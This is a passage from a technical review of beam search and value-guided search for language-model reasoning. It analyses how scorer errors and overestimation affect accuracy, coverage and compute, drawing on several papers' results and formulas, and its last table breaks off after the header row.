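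Perplexity is also not a learned value function, so these losses are evidence about a weak scorer rather than about overestimation by a value model. The PRM is closer to a value model because its labels came from the outcomes of completions. With the PRM, no model did worse at width 4 than at width 1, and Mistral's dip at width 3 is within the margin of error. Dalal and colleagues did not go beyond 16 candidates because each run on a single subject at width 4 took about a week on one A100 GPU.

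### Wrong answers with higher scores

Dalal and colleagues looked more closely at Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions with perplexity as the scorer. Accuracy fell from 63.0% at beam width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In one problem, a path with the wrong answer C scored −3.0405 and one with the correct answer A scored −3.0496. The program chose C because its score was 0.009 higher, a difference of less than 1% in perplexity. This was presumably the choice of a final answer rather than the loss of a partial solution, because both paths already contained an answer and a beam of width 4 normally has room for the second-best path.

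Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong path consistently had the higher score, for example −2.84 compared with −6.71, which they call reward inversion. But a search that selects for high scores will usually find a higher-scoring path than a single sample does, whether or not its answer is right. Showing that the scores were misleading would also require examining the questions where the wider search replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. Those correct answers probably had higher scores too.

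The score margin, the difference between the two highest scores in a selection, may be more informative. It was below 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections in this subject. Dalal and colleagues take such small margins as a sign that the scorer is choosing almost at random. A developer can measure the margin without knowing the correct answers, so this check also works on new questions.

But a small margin can have harmless causes. Two correct partial solutions may deserve nearly the same score. Margins also shrink as the pool grows. With independent normal scores, the average difference between the top two falls from 0.73 standard deviations with 4 candidates to 0.48 with 16. A threshold of 0.1 also means something different for a PRM, whose scores lie between 0 and 1. A large margin doesn't guarantee that the top candidate is correct either, since a scorer can rate a wrong candidate far above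 the others.

### Does search do harm beyond the limit?

Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, which they acknowledge are not directly observable. They used the accuracy results to infer a limit of about 2 candidates for perplexity and at least 16 for the PRM, so the results are consistent with the formula but do not test it.

*STEP* (2026) provides separate evidence that perplexity is a weak scorer. For four question sets, it reports the probability that a random correct answer gets a better perplexity score than a random wrong one. This probability was between 53% and 58%, where 50% is chance. If the errors are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to a $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.1 to 0.3. This is only a rough guide to beam search, because it compares finished answers to different questions, whereas a search compares partial solutions to the same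 question.

The formula gives the point at which the best wrong score is expected to overtake the correct one. This does not mean that choosing by score has become worse than choosing at random. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the correct candidate has the highest score is

$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi\!\left(x - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integral considers each possible score of the correct candidate and multiplies its density by the chance that all the wrong candidates score lower. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives the general formula for finding one signal among several alternatives. The percentages below are the author's own calculation from Dalal and colleagues' assumptions and do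 not appear in their work.

| Candidates | Random pick correct | Top score correct, $\Delta/\sigma = 1$ | Top score correct, $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 88% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 44% |

For $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, the proposed limit is 2.6 candidates, but even with 16 candidates the scorer picks the correct one 26% of the time, about four times as often as a random pick would. For $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$, the proposed limit is 16 candidates. Nothing unusual happens at that number, and the top-scored candidate is correct 70% of the time.

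The percentages fall down each column because the model always has exactly one correct candidate, so every added candidate is wrong. A language model that samples more steps will usually produce more correct ones too. Suppose instead that each candidate independently has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct, and that $\Delta/\sigma$ is still 1. By the same method, the top-scored candidate is correct 6% of the time with 1 candidate, 13% with 4, 23% with 16 and 34% with 64. Accuracy keeps rising well past the limit, as the earlier analysis of normal errors of equal size would predict.

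Dalal and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that some wrong candidate outscores the correct one:

$$\left(1 + \frac{(\Delta-B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

At the limit, $B = \Delta$ and the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out, but exceeding the limit does not prove harm. The bound is also loose for smaller pools. With 4 candidates and $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$, it allows an error rate of 48%, even with the more accurate of the two expressions for $B$, while the actual rate is 12%.

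Dalal and colleagues describe $\hat k$ in two incompatible ways. In one passage, they call it a lower bound on the safe beam width, so search may still help beyond it. Elsewhere, they write that widening the beam beyond $\hat k$ "actively degrades performance". Their proof supports the lower bound. They note that their model is pessimistic, since real pools often contain several correct candidates and beam search keeps more than one.

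The approximation for $B$ lowers the limit further because it overstates the bias. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives $2.33\sigma$, while the paper's more accurate expression gives $1.77\sigma$. With the more accurate bias, the best wrong score catches up at about 5 candidates instead of 2.6 when $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, and at about 60 instead of 16 when $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$.

### Beam width and pool size

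Because each survivor produces $k$ continuations, a wider beam in these experiments also keeps a smaller share of the candidates. The program keeps 2 of 4 at width 2 and 4 of 16 at width 4. If one candidate is correct and $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, that candidate survives 80% of the time at width 2 and 61% at width 4. If the program kept 8 of the 16, the correct candidate would survive 83% of the time. A larger pool is therefore not necessarily riskier if the program keeps the same share of it.

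He and colleagues separate the two settings by fixing the number of samples drawn from each partial solution. With that number fixed, a wider beam lowers the risk of losing the correct path in their bound, described earlier. Their analysis has a separate term for errors by the reward model that chooses the final answer, and neither a wider beam nor more samples reduces that term.

He and colleagues prove a guarantee for likelihood scores, but it does not apply if wrong paths tend to be more predictable than the correct one. Because likelihood is closely related to perplexity, this tendency would also explain why perplexity-guided search could lose accuracy.

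Noise that is centered on the true quality and equally large for all candidates cannot explain such a loss. If $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.3, the one correct candidate among 16 gets the top score about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. If the scores carry no information about correctness, search chooses at random. Accuracy can fall below that of ordinary sampling only if something favors wrong candidates. The scorer may systematically rate them higher; at $\Delta/\sigma = -0.3$, the top-scored candidate is correct less than 4% of the time. Its errors may also have a larger variance for wrong candidates, as discussed earlier.

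### Up to 100 candidates

Experiments with larger pools did find losses with a PRM. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, ran beam search on mathematics problems with 4, 8, 20 and 100 candidates per stage. They trained four scorers from the same 4-billion-parameter language model. One was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Another, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), learned which partial solutions most increased the success rates of six small language models, compared with starting from scratch. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and GAOKAO2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems.

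| Model and test | Scorer | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| | PUM | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GAOKAO2023 | PRM | 39.0% | 37.9% | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| | PUM | 44.9% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | PRM | 66.4% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| | PUM | 71.8% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GAOKAO2023 | PRM | 58.7% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 42.3% |
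| | PUM | 61.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

In three of the four cases, the PRM's accuracy was much lower with 100 candidates than with 4. PUM's accuracy did not decline in any of them, so at least one scorer can handle 100 candidates.

A third scorer learned to predict values, which makes it the closest of the four to a learned value function. Its accuracy with Llama on MATH-500 rose from 42.8% with 4 candidates to 53.0% with 100. Its largest drop from one pool size to the next was 2.2 points, with Qwen on MATH-500. The fourth scorer used Math-Shepherd's labels but learned to connect partial solutions to final outcomes. Its accuracy did not collapse as the PRM's did, and it reached 65.6% with Llama on MATH-500, so the labels alone did not cause the PRM's drops in accuracy.

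Examples from the searches suggest that the PRM systematically overrates long solutions. On a problem about teacups, it favored a 478-token solution that reached the right answer, repeated it and then began restating the task. PUM favored a correct solution of 195 tokens. On a calculus problem, the PRM's choice was 1,122 tokens long and ended without a usable answer. Zhou and colleagues used the lowest step score as the PRM's rating of a solution. Repeating a correct statement probably does little to lower that rating, whereas a new calculation risks an error. A larger pool contains more solutions that the PRM overrates in this way. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unfinished solutions rather than wrong reasoning.

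### Choosing a pool size in practice

The formula needs $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to give a beam width, but a small trial can help when they are unknown. Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing width 2 with width 1 on problems with known answers. If width 2 does not help, the scorer is probably too weak to justify a wider search.

An improvement at width 2 does not show that a much larger search is safe. With Qwen on GAOKAO2023, the PRM's accuracy rose steadily up to 20 candidates and then fell by 19 points at 100. The trial should therefore include the largest pool the developer intends to use. It also needs enough questions, because at an accuracy near 70%, a test on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, almost as large as Qwen's gain from the PRM in Dalal and colleagues' experiment.

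A developer with known answers can also compare the scores of correct and wrong candidates directly. Dalal and colleagues suggest estimating $\Delta/\sigma$ from the separation between the two groups. Their formula assumes equal spreads, so it also helps to check each group's spread and highest scores. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* shows that when the spreads differ, the best choice is the candidate whose score is most probable among correct candidates relative to wrong ones, which need not be the candidate with the highest score. Without known answers, score margins can flag a weak scorer, as long as the developer compares pools of the same size.

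A better scorer helped more than a wider beam in these experiments. At width 4, replacing perplexity with the PRM raised accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen, 11.1 for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral. In the one-correct-candidate model, raising $\Delta/\sigma$ from 1 to 2.33 increases the chance of picking the correct candidate out of 16 from 26% to 70%, so the advantage of a better scorer does not depend on the proposed limit.

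Dalal and colleagues also suggest subtracting the estimated bias $B$ from the highest score, but they have not tested this. Subtracting $B$ from every score would leave the ranking unchanged, and if only the top score were reduced, the search would often pick the runner-up even when the top candidate was better.

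## What happens to accuracy and compute when guided search is scaled up?

Guided search makes many selections in a row, so testing it requires running complete searches of different sizes and comparing them with independent sampling. The result depends heavily on whether researchers report coverage or check the single answer that the program returns. It also depends on how they count compute, because two searches that finish the same number of solutions may have generated very different amounts of text.

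### Coverage as the beam grows

Yu and colleagues measured the coverage of step-level beam search. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH problems. For each language model, they trained a value model on the final answers of that model's own solutions and a PRM on Math-Shepherd's labels. The search kept b partial solutions after each step and generated eight continuations of each. The researchers compared the b completed solutions with b independent ones.

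On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one solution per problem. By 16 solutions repeated sampling was ahead, and at 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value model's search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Guided search's coverage still rose as b increased, but more slowly than repeated sampling's.

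In another test, the program always kept 8 partial solutions but chose them from a growing number of candidates. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. This is stronger evidence of a selection problem, because the number of final solutions stayed the same.

The table shows how far guided search with DeepSeekMath was ahead of repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage. For the last two rows, the researchers left Level 5, the hardest level, out of the training data.

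| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

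The deficits at 32 solutions are generally larger on harder problems. Leaving a level out of training increased the value model's deficit by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5, but increased the PRM's deficit by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The language model that wrote the solutions had not trained on that level either, so these changes do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar problems on the scorer. The test set has 500 problems, or about 100 per level.

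### Coverage, accuracy and equal work

A wider beam adds less variety than the same number of independent attempts, because its partial solutions often share an ancestor and inherit any mistakes in it.

Guided search can have lower coverage than repeated sampling and still give more accurate final answers. Suppose guided search leads to the correct answer on 70% of problems and to a single wrong answer on each of the rest. Its coverage and accuracy are both 70% at any beam width. Repeated sampling might produce a correct solution for 90% of the same problems, but a selection rule might choose a correct one for only 60% of all the problems. Yu and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of selected answers. They point out that coverage is the relevant measure when a proof checker or a set of unit tests can identify a correct solution.

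With only one solution there is nothing to select, so coverage equals accuracy, and guided search was ahead on every level in the table. But it wrote eight candidates for every step it kept, so one guided solution took roughly as much text as eight independent ones. A fair comparison at equal compute is therefore between one guided solution and 8 independent ones, or between 4 and 32.

This adjustment makes guided search look worse on coverage. On MATH, four independent solutions already matched the coverage of a value-guided search that kept four. Eight independent solutions therefore probably solved more problems than a search that kept one, using about the same compute. Coverage doesn't measure whether a program could have picked the correct solution out of the eight.

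### Usable partial solutions that the scorer dropped

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined every selection in value-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They had the language model finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate usable if any completion reached the correct answer. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, involved a selection failure, in which some candidates were usable but the value model kept none of them. In the remaining failures, the language model had not produced a usable candidate at some step.

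The generous definition of "usable" probably inflates these percentages on hard problems. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 1% chance of leading to a correct answer. Each has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 completions, so about nine or ten will count as usable by luck. Any eight candidates then have a 28% chance of including no usable ones. This would count as a selection failure, although no other choice would have been better. Selection failures were most common when few candidates were usable, which either a poor scorer or this kind of luck would explain.

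In a further test that avoids part of this difficulty, the researchers replaced the fixed ranking with a random draw in which a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0. This nearly random selection kept a usable candidate more often than the value model's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the unseen levels.

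The value model's scores may still have been informative about individual candidates. The eight highest-scoring candidates are likely to resemble one another, so all eight can be unusable, while a random draw covers more approaches. The experiment shows that keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates was a poor way to retain at least one good option.

### Final accuracy and the tokens it took

Cinquin and colleagues checked the answers the program returned. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues developed for the same model family. The table shows average accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems and the number of tokens generated.

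| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Beam search keeping 1 of 6 | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search keeping 1 of 20 | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search keeping 4 of 24 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search keeping 4 of 24 used 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search used 11 times as many. Neither was significantly less accurate, so the results suggest that these searches wasted computation but don't show that they reduced accuracy. Beam search keeping 1 of 6 was the only search that used fewer tokens than best-of-8, and it was 1.1 points less accurate.

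Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 more than tripled token use without improving accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a rule that decides how many candidates to write at each step. The program fits a probability distribution to the scores so far, uses it to estimate how much another candidate would raise the top score, and stops when the expected increase is smaller than a set threshold. Two versions of this rule reached 70.5% and 71.4% accuracy, which was also no improvement.

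Monte Carlo tree search had a low average accuracy because of one problem set, the science and technology questions from the MMLU benchmark, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%.

Greedy best-first search extends whichever partial solution has the highest score anywhere in the tree. It reached an answer on only 52.7% of problems, which explains much of its low accuracy. A short partial solution contains fewer steps where an error could occur, so it may keep outscoring longer ones and cause the search to return to early steps. A version that gave extra weight to longer partial solutions reached an answer on 57.1% of problems and had an accuracy of 48.1%.

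The PRM's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that search performs poorly because it relies on these less reliable early scores, whereas best-of-8 can use the final score. Their explanation is plausible, but even a perfect value function would show weaker correlation early on, when the outcome is still undecided. Correlation over many problems also partly reflects how well the PRM recognizes easy problems, an ability that does not help it choose between candidates for the same problem.

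### Easy and hard problems

In an influential 2024 experiment, Snell and colleagues compared search methods at equal budgets, using a PaLM 2 model on MATH and a PRM trained on that model's own completions. A budget of N meant N complete solutions for best-of-N, or N candidates at each step for beam search. The largest budget was 256. By the same measure, the widest beam that Yu and colleagues tested, with 32 survivors, also had a budget of 256.

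Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew, and beam search often fell behind. Lookahead search, which writes a few more steps before scoring a candidate, generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. The extra steps should have made the scores more accurate, but they left fewer candidates to choose from.

The researchers sorted problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, but best-of-N did not. Beam search did consistently better than best-of-N on the next two groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Choosing the search method and its settings by difficulty nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the generation, for example 16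 solutions instead of 64. This comparison does not count the compute used to estimate difficulty.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the largest deficits on hard problems. The two results are compatible because one measures coverage and the other measures accuracy. On easy problems, almost any method finds a correct solution, so differences in coverage are small, but a flawed scorer can still replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On hard problems, a large independent sample may contain one correct solution, which raises coverage but improves accuracy only if the program selects it.

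### Searches that choose between two candidates

Wang and colleagues reported gains from value-guided search on long reasoning texts. To train their value model, they took solutions written by DeepSeek models of four sizes, cut them at random points, and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish them. The value model learned from about 2.5 million of these completions.

In the paper's pseudocode, a search with a budget of N keeps N/2 partial solutions, writes two continuations of each and keeps the better one. Every partial solution therefore has a descendant at the next stage. The accompanying description instead has the search rank continuations of different partial solutions against one another. For larger budgets, the program divides the work among separate search trees. Each continuation is a block of 4,096 tokens and solutions are limited to 16,384, so there are at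 most four selections. The program then takes a vote weighted by the value model's scores.

The test consisted of 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. With the smallest model and a budget of 256, guided search solved 45.7%. (The abstract gives a budget of 64 for this figure, but the detailed results give 256.) A simple majority vote over 256 independent solutions reached 39.7%, and a vote weighted by the same value model reached 43.2%. Scoring finished solutions therefore added 3.5 points to the simple vote, and search added another 2.5. The standard deviations of the two results are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the size of search's contribution is uncertain.

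A control experiment gives better evidence that the value model's choices helped. It used the same search and the same weighted vote at the end, but chose the blocks at random. Its accuracy was lower than guided search's at every budget, and a mixture of random and guided trees had accuracy roughly in between.

Wang and colleagues also varied the search while keeping the budget fixed. Two continuations per partial solution worked better than larger numbers, and blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy. Guided search had no advantage over independent sampling when the program returned the highest-scoring solution instead of taking a vote. All three results fit overestimation, because scoring errors have more influence when the search compares more candidates, selects more often or chooses the final answer by score. But writing many continuations of one partial solution also reduces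 variety, so overestimation may not be the only cause.

The choice of scorer also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the value model with the Math-Shepherd PRM or the Qwen PRM, search added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote. Neither PRM had been trained on long reasoning texts like these, and the researchers suggest that the texts were out of distribution for both.

Some of the gain may also come from the length limit. Up to half of the base model's solutions hit the limit without finishing, and the value model had learned to score unfinished solutions as failures. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 for the base model. So a search that only avoided overlong solutions would also have improved the results.

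With larger language models, guided search beat a simple majority vote by 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 14 billion. On AIME 2025, guided search with the 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points below the vote. The larger models' texts were probably less familiar to the value model, but the budget also fell from 256 to 128 and then to 64, so model size is not the only difference.

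The same approach also worked outside mathematics. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks trained a language-model agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. In one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, the agent has to find a single person or thing that meets several conditions described across about 100,000 documents. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on the agent's own attempts. At each step the agent wrote two candidates, and the program kept the one the value model scored higher. With 17 parallel searches and a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single attempt to 70.4%. The weighted vote did better than a simple majority vote or picking the top-scored answer.

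This search generated about as much text as 34 ordinary attempts, so comparing it with a single attempt does not isolate the benefit of guidance. A related agent, trained on two tasks instead of one, made 20 independent attempts and combined their answers without a value model. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 58.5% to 69.5%. The test had 230 questions, which gives each result a standard error of about 3 percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether guidance was better than independent attempts with the same amount of compute.

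Training the scorer on the guided model's own work does not guarantee success. Snell and colleagues did this, as did Yu and colleagues for their value model, and both saw the advantage of guided search disappear at larger sizes. The two searches with clear gains at large budgets also limited each choice to two candidates, ran many searches in parallel and ended with a weighted vote. The agent in *KARL* often took dozens of steps, so keeping the number of selections small does not seem essential.

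### Accuracy per operation

Wang and colleagues estimate that generating each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and they assume that every solution reaches the length limit. The table applies these estimates to the results on the 120 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

| Language model | Method | Operations (quadrillions) | Accuracy |
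|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | One attempt | 0.05 | 19.4% |
| 1.5 billion | Majority vote of 256 | 12.6 | 39.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Guided search, budget 256 | 12.6 | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | One attempt | 0.23 | 38.2% |
| 7 billion | Majority vote of 128 | 29.4 | 50.5% |
| 7 billion | Guided search, budget 128 | 29.4 | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | One attempt | 0.46 | 49.8% |
| 14 billion | Majority vote of 64 | 29.4 | 59.6% |
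| 14 billion | Guided search, budget 64 | 29.4 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One attempt | 1.2 | 60.8% |

For a given language model, guided search was more accurate than a majority vote with the same amount of generation. But a larger model could often reach the same accuracy with much less compute. A single attempt by the 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate than guided search with the smallest model, which took 27 times as many operations. DeepSeek-R1 matched guided search with the 14-billion model using about one twenty-fourth of the compute. At about 29 quadrillion operations, a majority vote with the 14-billion model was 3.2 points more accurate than guided search with the 7-billion model. However, a larger model needs more memory, which may rule it out on some hardware.

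These figures leave out the compute used for scoring. Wang and colleagues put it at 0.024% of generation compute for the smallest model, but they count only one token per block. A separate value model has to process every token of a text to score it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1.5-billion-parameter value model roughly doubles the total compute for a language model of the same size and adds about 11% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Scoring adds proportionally less time than compute, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

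The compute used for scoring reduces the advantage of guided search over a simple majority vote, but it does not affect the comparison with the weighted vote, because that also requires running the value model on every solution.

Monte Carlo estimates can replace a learned value function during search, but they take a lot of compute. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a Monte Carlo tree search of this kind on a single mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. Sampling 256 solutions of 16,384 tokens each would use about 4 million tokens. The search also backtracked repeatedly from partial solutions with estimated values as high as 1.0, probably because of the bonus for exploring less-visited branches.

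### Larger models

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search on models with up to 671 billion parameters. The search scored text by the probability the language model itself gave it, so these results do not concern a learned value function. The table compares beam search of width 8 with a majority vote of eight solutions on AIME 2024. Token counts are averages over four question sets.

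| Model | Beam search | Majority vote | Tokens, beam search | Tokens, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 34,800 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 33,100 | 35,800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 90.0% | 98,900 | 89,600 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.7% | 83.3% | 107,000 | 106,000 |

The two methods generated similar amounts of text for these models, so the comparison is at nearly equal compute. Across the seven models with results for both methods, each tested on four question sets, beam search was less accurate in 24 of 28 cases, equally accurate in two and more accurate in two. Each AIME set has at most 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is only one or two answers, but the direction is consistent.

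Widening the beam did not help DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B either, and their accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of 2. Dalal and colleagues had seen a similar but less certain decline with perplexity in two of three small models. Making a language model larger evidently does not make its own probability a good guide to correctness.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes an unsuccessful attempt at tree search. DeepSeek's developers tried Monte Carlo tree search and PRMs early in the project and abandoned both. They wanted to use tree search for training. The search would find better solutions, the language model and value model would learn from them, and the improved models would then guide the next search.

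*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, gives two reasons why this failed. There are exponentially more possible texts than chess positions, so the developers limited the number of continuations from each state, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough at each step, and this prevented the repeated improvement they wanted. For PRMs, the developers mention reward hacking and the difficulty of defining and judging a step.

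This account concerns a training method and includes no accuracy figures for the failed attempts. The developers add that their experience does not prove the methods unworkable, and they accept that tree search can help a trained model answer questions. For *DeepSeek-R1*, they report that majority voting raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among those attempts could have added only 3.3 points over majority voting.

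### Measured and inferred overestimation

The results above are only indirect evidence of overestimation because they measure accuracy, coverage and rankings. A direct test would compare the scores of the partial solutions selected during search with how often the language model finishes them correctly.

Snell and colleagues found that accuracy on easy problems fell as the budget grew, and they infer that search exploited errors in the PRM. In some examples, search favored solutions that ended with repetitive, uninformative steps or were only one or two steps long. These examples suggest that the PRM systematically overrated certain kinds of text, an error that would remain even if random noise averaged out. Cinquin and colleagues show that scores correlate less with correctness at earlier steps of a solution, but a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

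Park and colleagues did measure large overestimates, but only for partial solutions from ordinary sampling, which leaves open how much search adds.

Yu and colleagues came closest to making the missing measurement. At every selection, they had a score and 16 completions for each of the 64 candidates, but they used the completions only to label candidates as usable or not. The same data could show whether the gap between score and success rate was larger for the eight candidates the value model kept than for the 56 it dropped.

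## What reduces the damage?

Lowering an inflated score improves a search only if it changes which partial solutions the program keeps or which answer it returns. Dalal and colleagues propose a bias correction but do not test it. They suggest estimating the scorer's noise from the variance of the scores at each selection. This variance also includes real differences between candidates, so it overstates the noise. For example, if true values and errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14.

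Rescoring the chosen candidate with a second scorer, as in double Q-learning, gives a less biased estimate of its value but doesn't change the choice. The Atari correction did change choices, because it lowered the scores of unfamiliar actions but not the score of the agent's usual action. Researchers have tried to change what language-model searches choose by training the scorer differently, measuring how uncertain each score is, and making selection depend less on the top score.

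### Training a more cautious scorer

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024), in *VerifierQ*, trained a verifier with Q-learning, so that the target for each step also depends on the predicted value of the next one:

$$\tfrac12\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The factor of one half keeps the values between 0 and 1, but it also makes them depend mostly on the current step and the next few. A step's own label has a weight of one half, the next label about a quarter, and the label five steps later 1.5%. The values therefore don't estimate the chance of a correct final answer.

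VerifierQ cannot try every possible next sentence, so it approximates the maximum Q-value with expectile regression. A second network, $V(s)$, learns from the Q-values of steps in the training data, with a larger penalty for predicting too low than too high. At $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty is nine times as large. For Q-values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the network would learn a value of 0.79, compared with a mean of 0.50.

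Approximating a maximum brings back the maximization bias. VerifierQ therefore adds a term from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data. The standard term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data, so unfamiliar text tends to get a low value instead of an inflated one. Qi and colleagues use expectiles in this term too, to adjust how strongly it lowers values.

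Qi and colleagues tested VerifierQ, a verifier with 1.1 billion parameters, on 256 solutions to each question, ranking solutions by their lowest step score. VerifierQ chose correct answers more often than a PRM trained on the same Math-Shepherd data, on both GSM8K and MATH. It also beat majority voting on GSM8K, but on MATH majority voting beat every verifier. On GSM8K, Q-learning without the conservative term did about as well as the PRM, which suggests that the conservative term produced the gain. However, Qi and colleagues chose the term's strength for each benchmark after comparing five settings on that benchmark. Training took about 10 hours, plus 4 hours for the PRM that VerifierQ starts from. The experiments only tested choosing among complete solutions, not guided search.

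Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, have no separate scorer. They study beam search over tokens, in which the language model's own probabilities decide which texts survive. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. In a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied behavior, the best policy has the same form:

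$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The researchers therefore treat the logits as an implicit Q-function. As with reasoning steps, the value of a token equals the value of the state it leads to, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. When the program adds up the log-probabilities of a text, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_T,a_T) - V(s_0).$$

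Beam search ranks texts by the left-hand side, which on this reading is the Q-value of the latest token, so an inflated Q-value can push a poor text to the top.

Values cannot be read directly from logits, because adding a constant to every logit in a state raises $V(s)$ by that constant without changing the probabilities or the ordinary training loss. Requiring $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ everywhere removes most of this freedom, but $V(s)$ then equals $V(s_0)$ plus the log-probability of the text so far, which measures how predictable the text is rather than how likely it is to end in a correct answer.

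The correction adds the loss $-\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ for every state in the demonstrated solutions, which raises $V(s)$ there. Gradient descent on this loss raises each logit in proportion to the token's probability, whereas an equal rise in all of a state's logits would leave beam search unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, one update of size 1 applied directly to the logits changes these to 80%, 14% and 6%. The added loss does not depend on which token the demonstration used, so it raises the probability of whichever token is already most probable. Greater confidence on text like the demonstrations may therefore explain the results better than a correction of values.

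The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on about 10,300 solutions. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, and beam search kept five candidate texts.

| Model and test | Ordinary training, greedy | Ordinary training, beam | With correction, greedy | With correction, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
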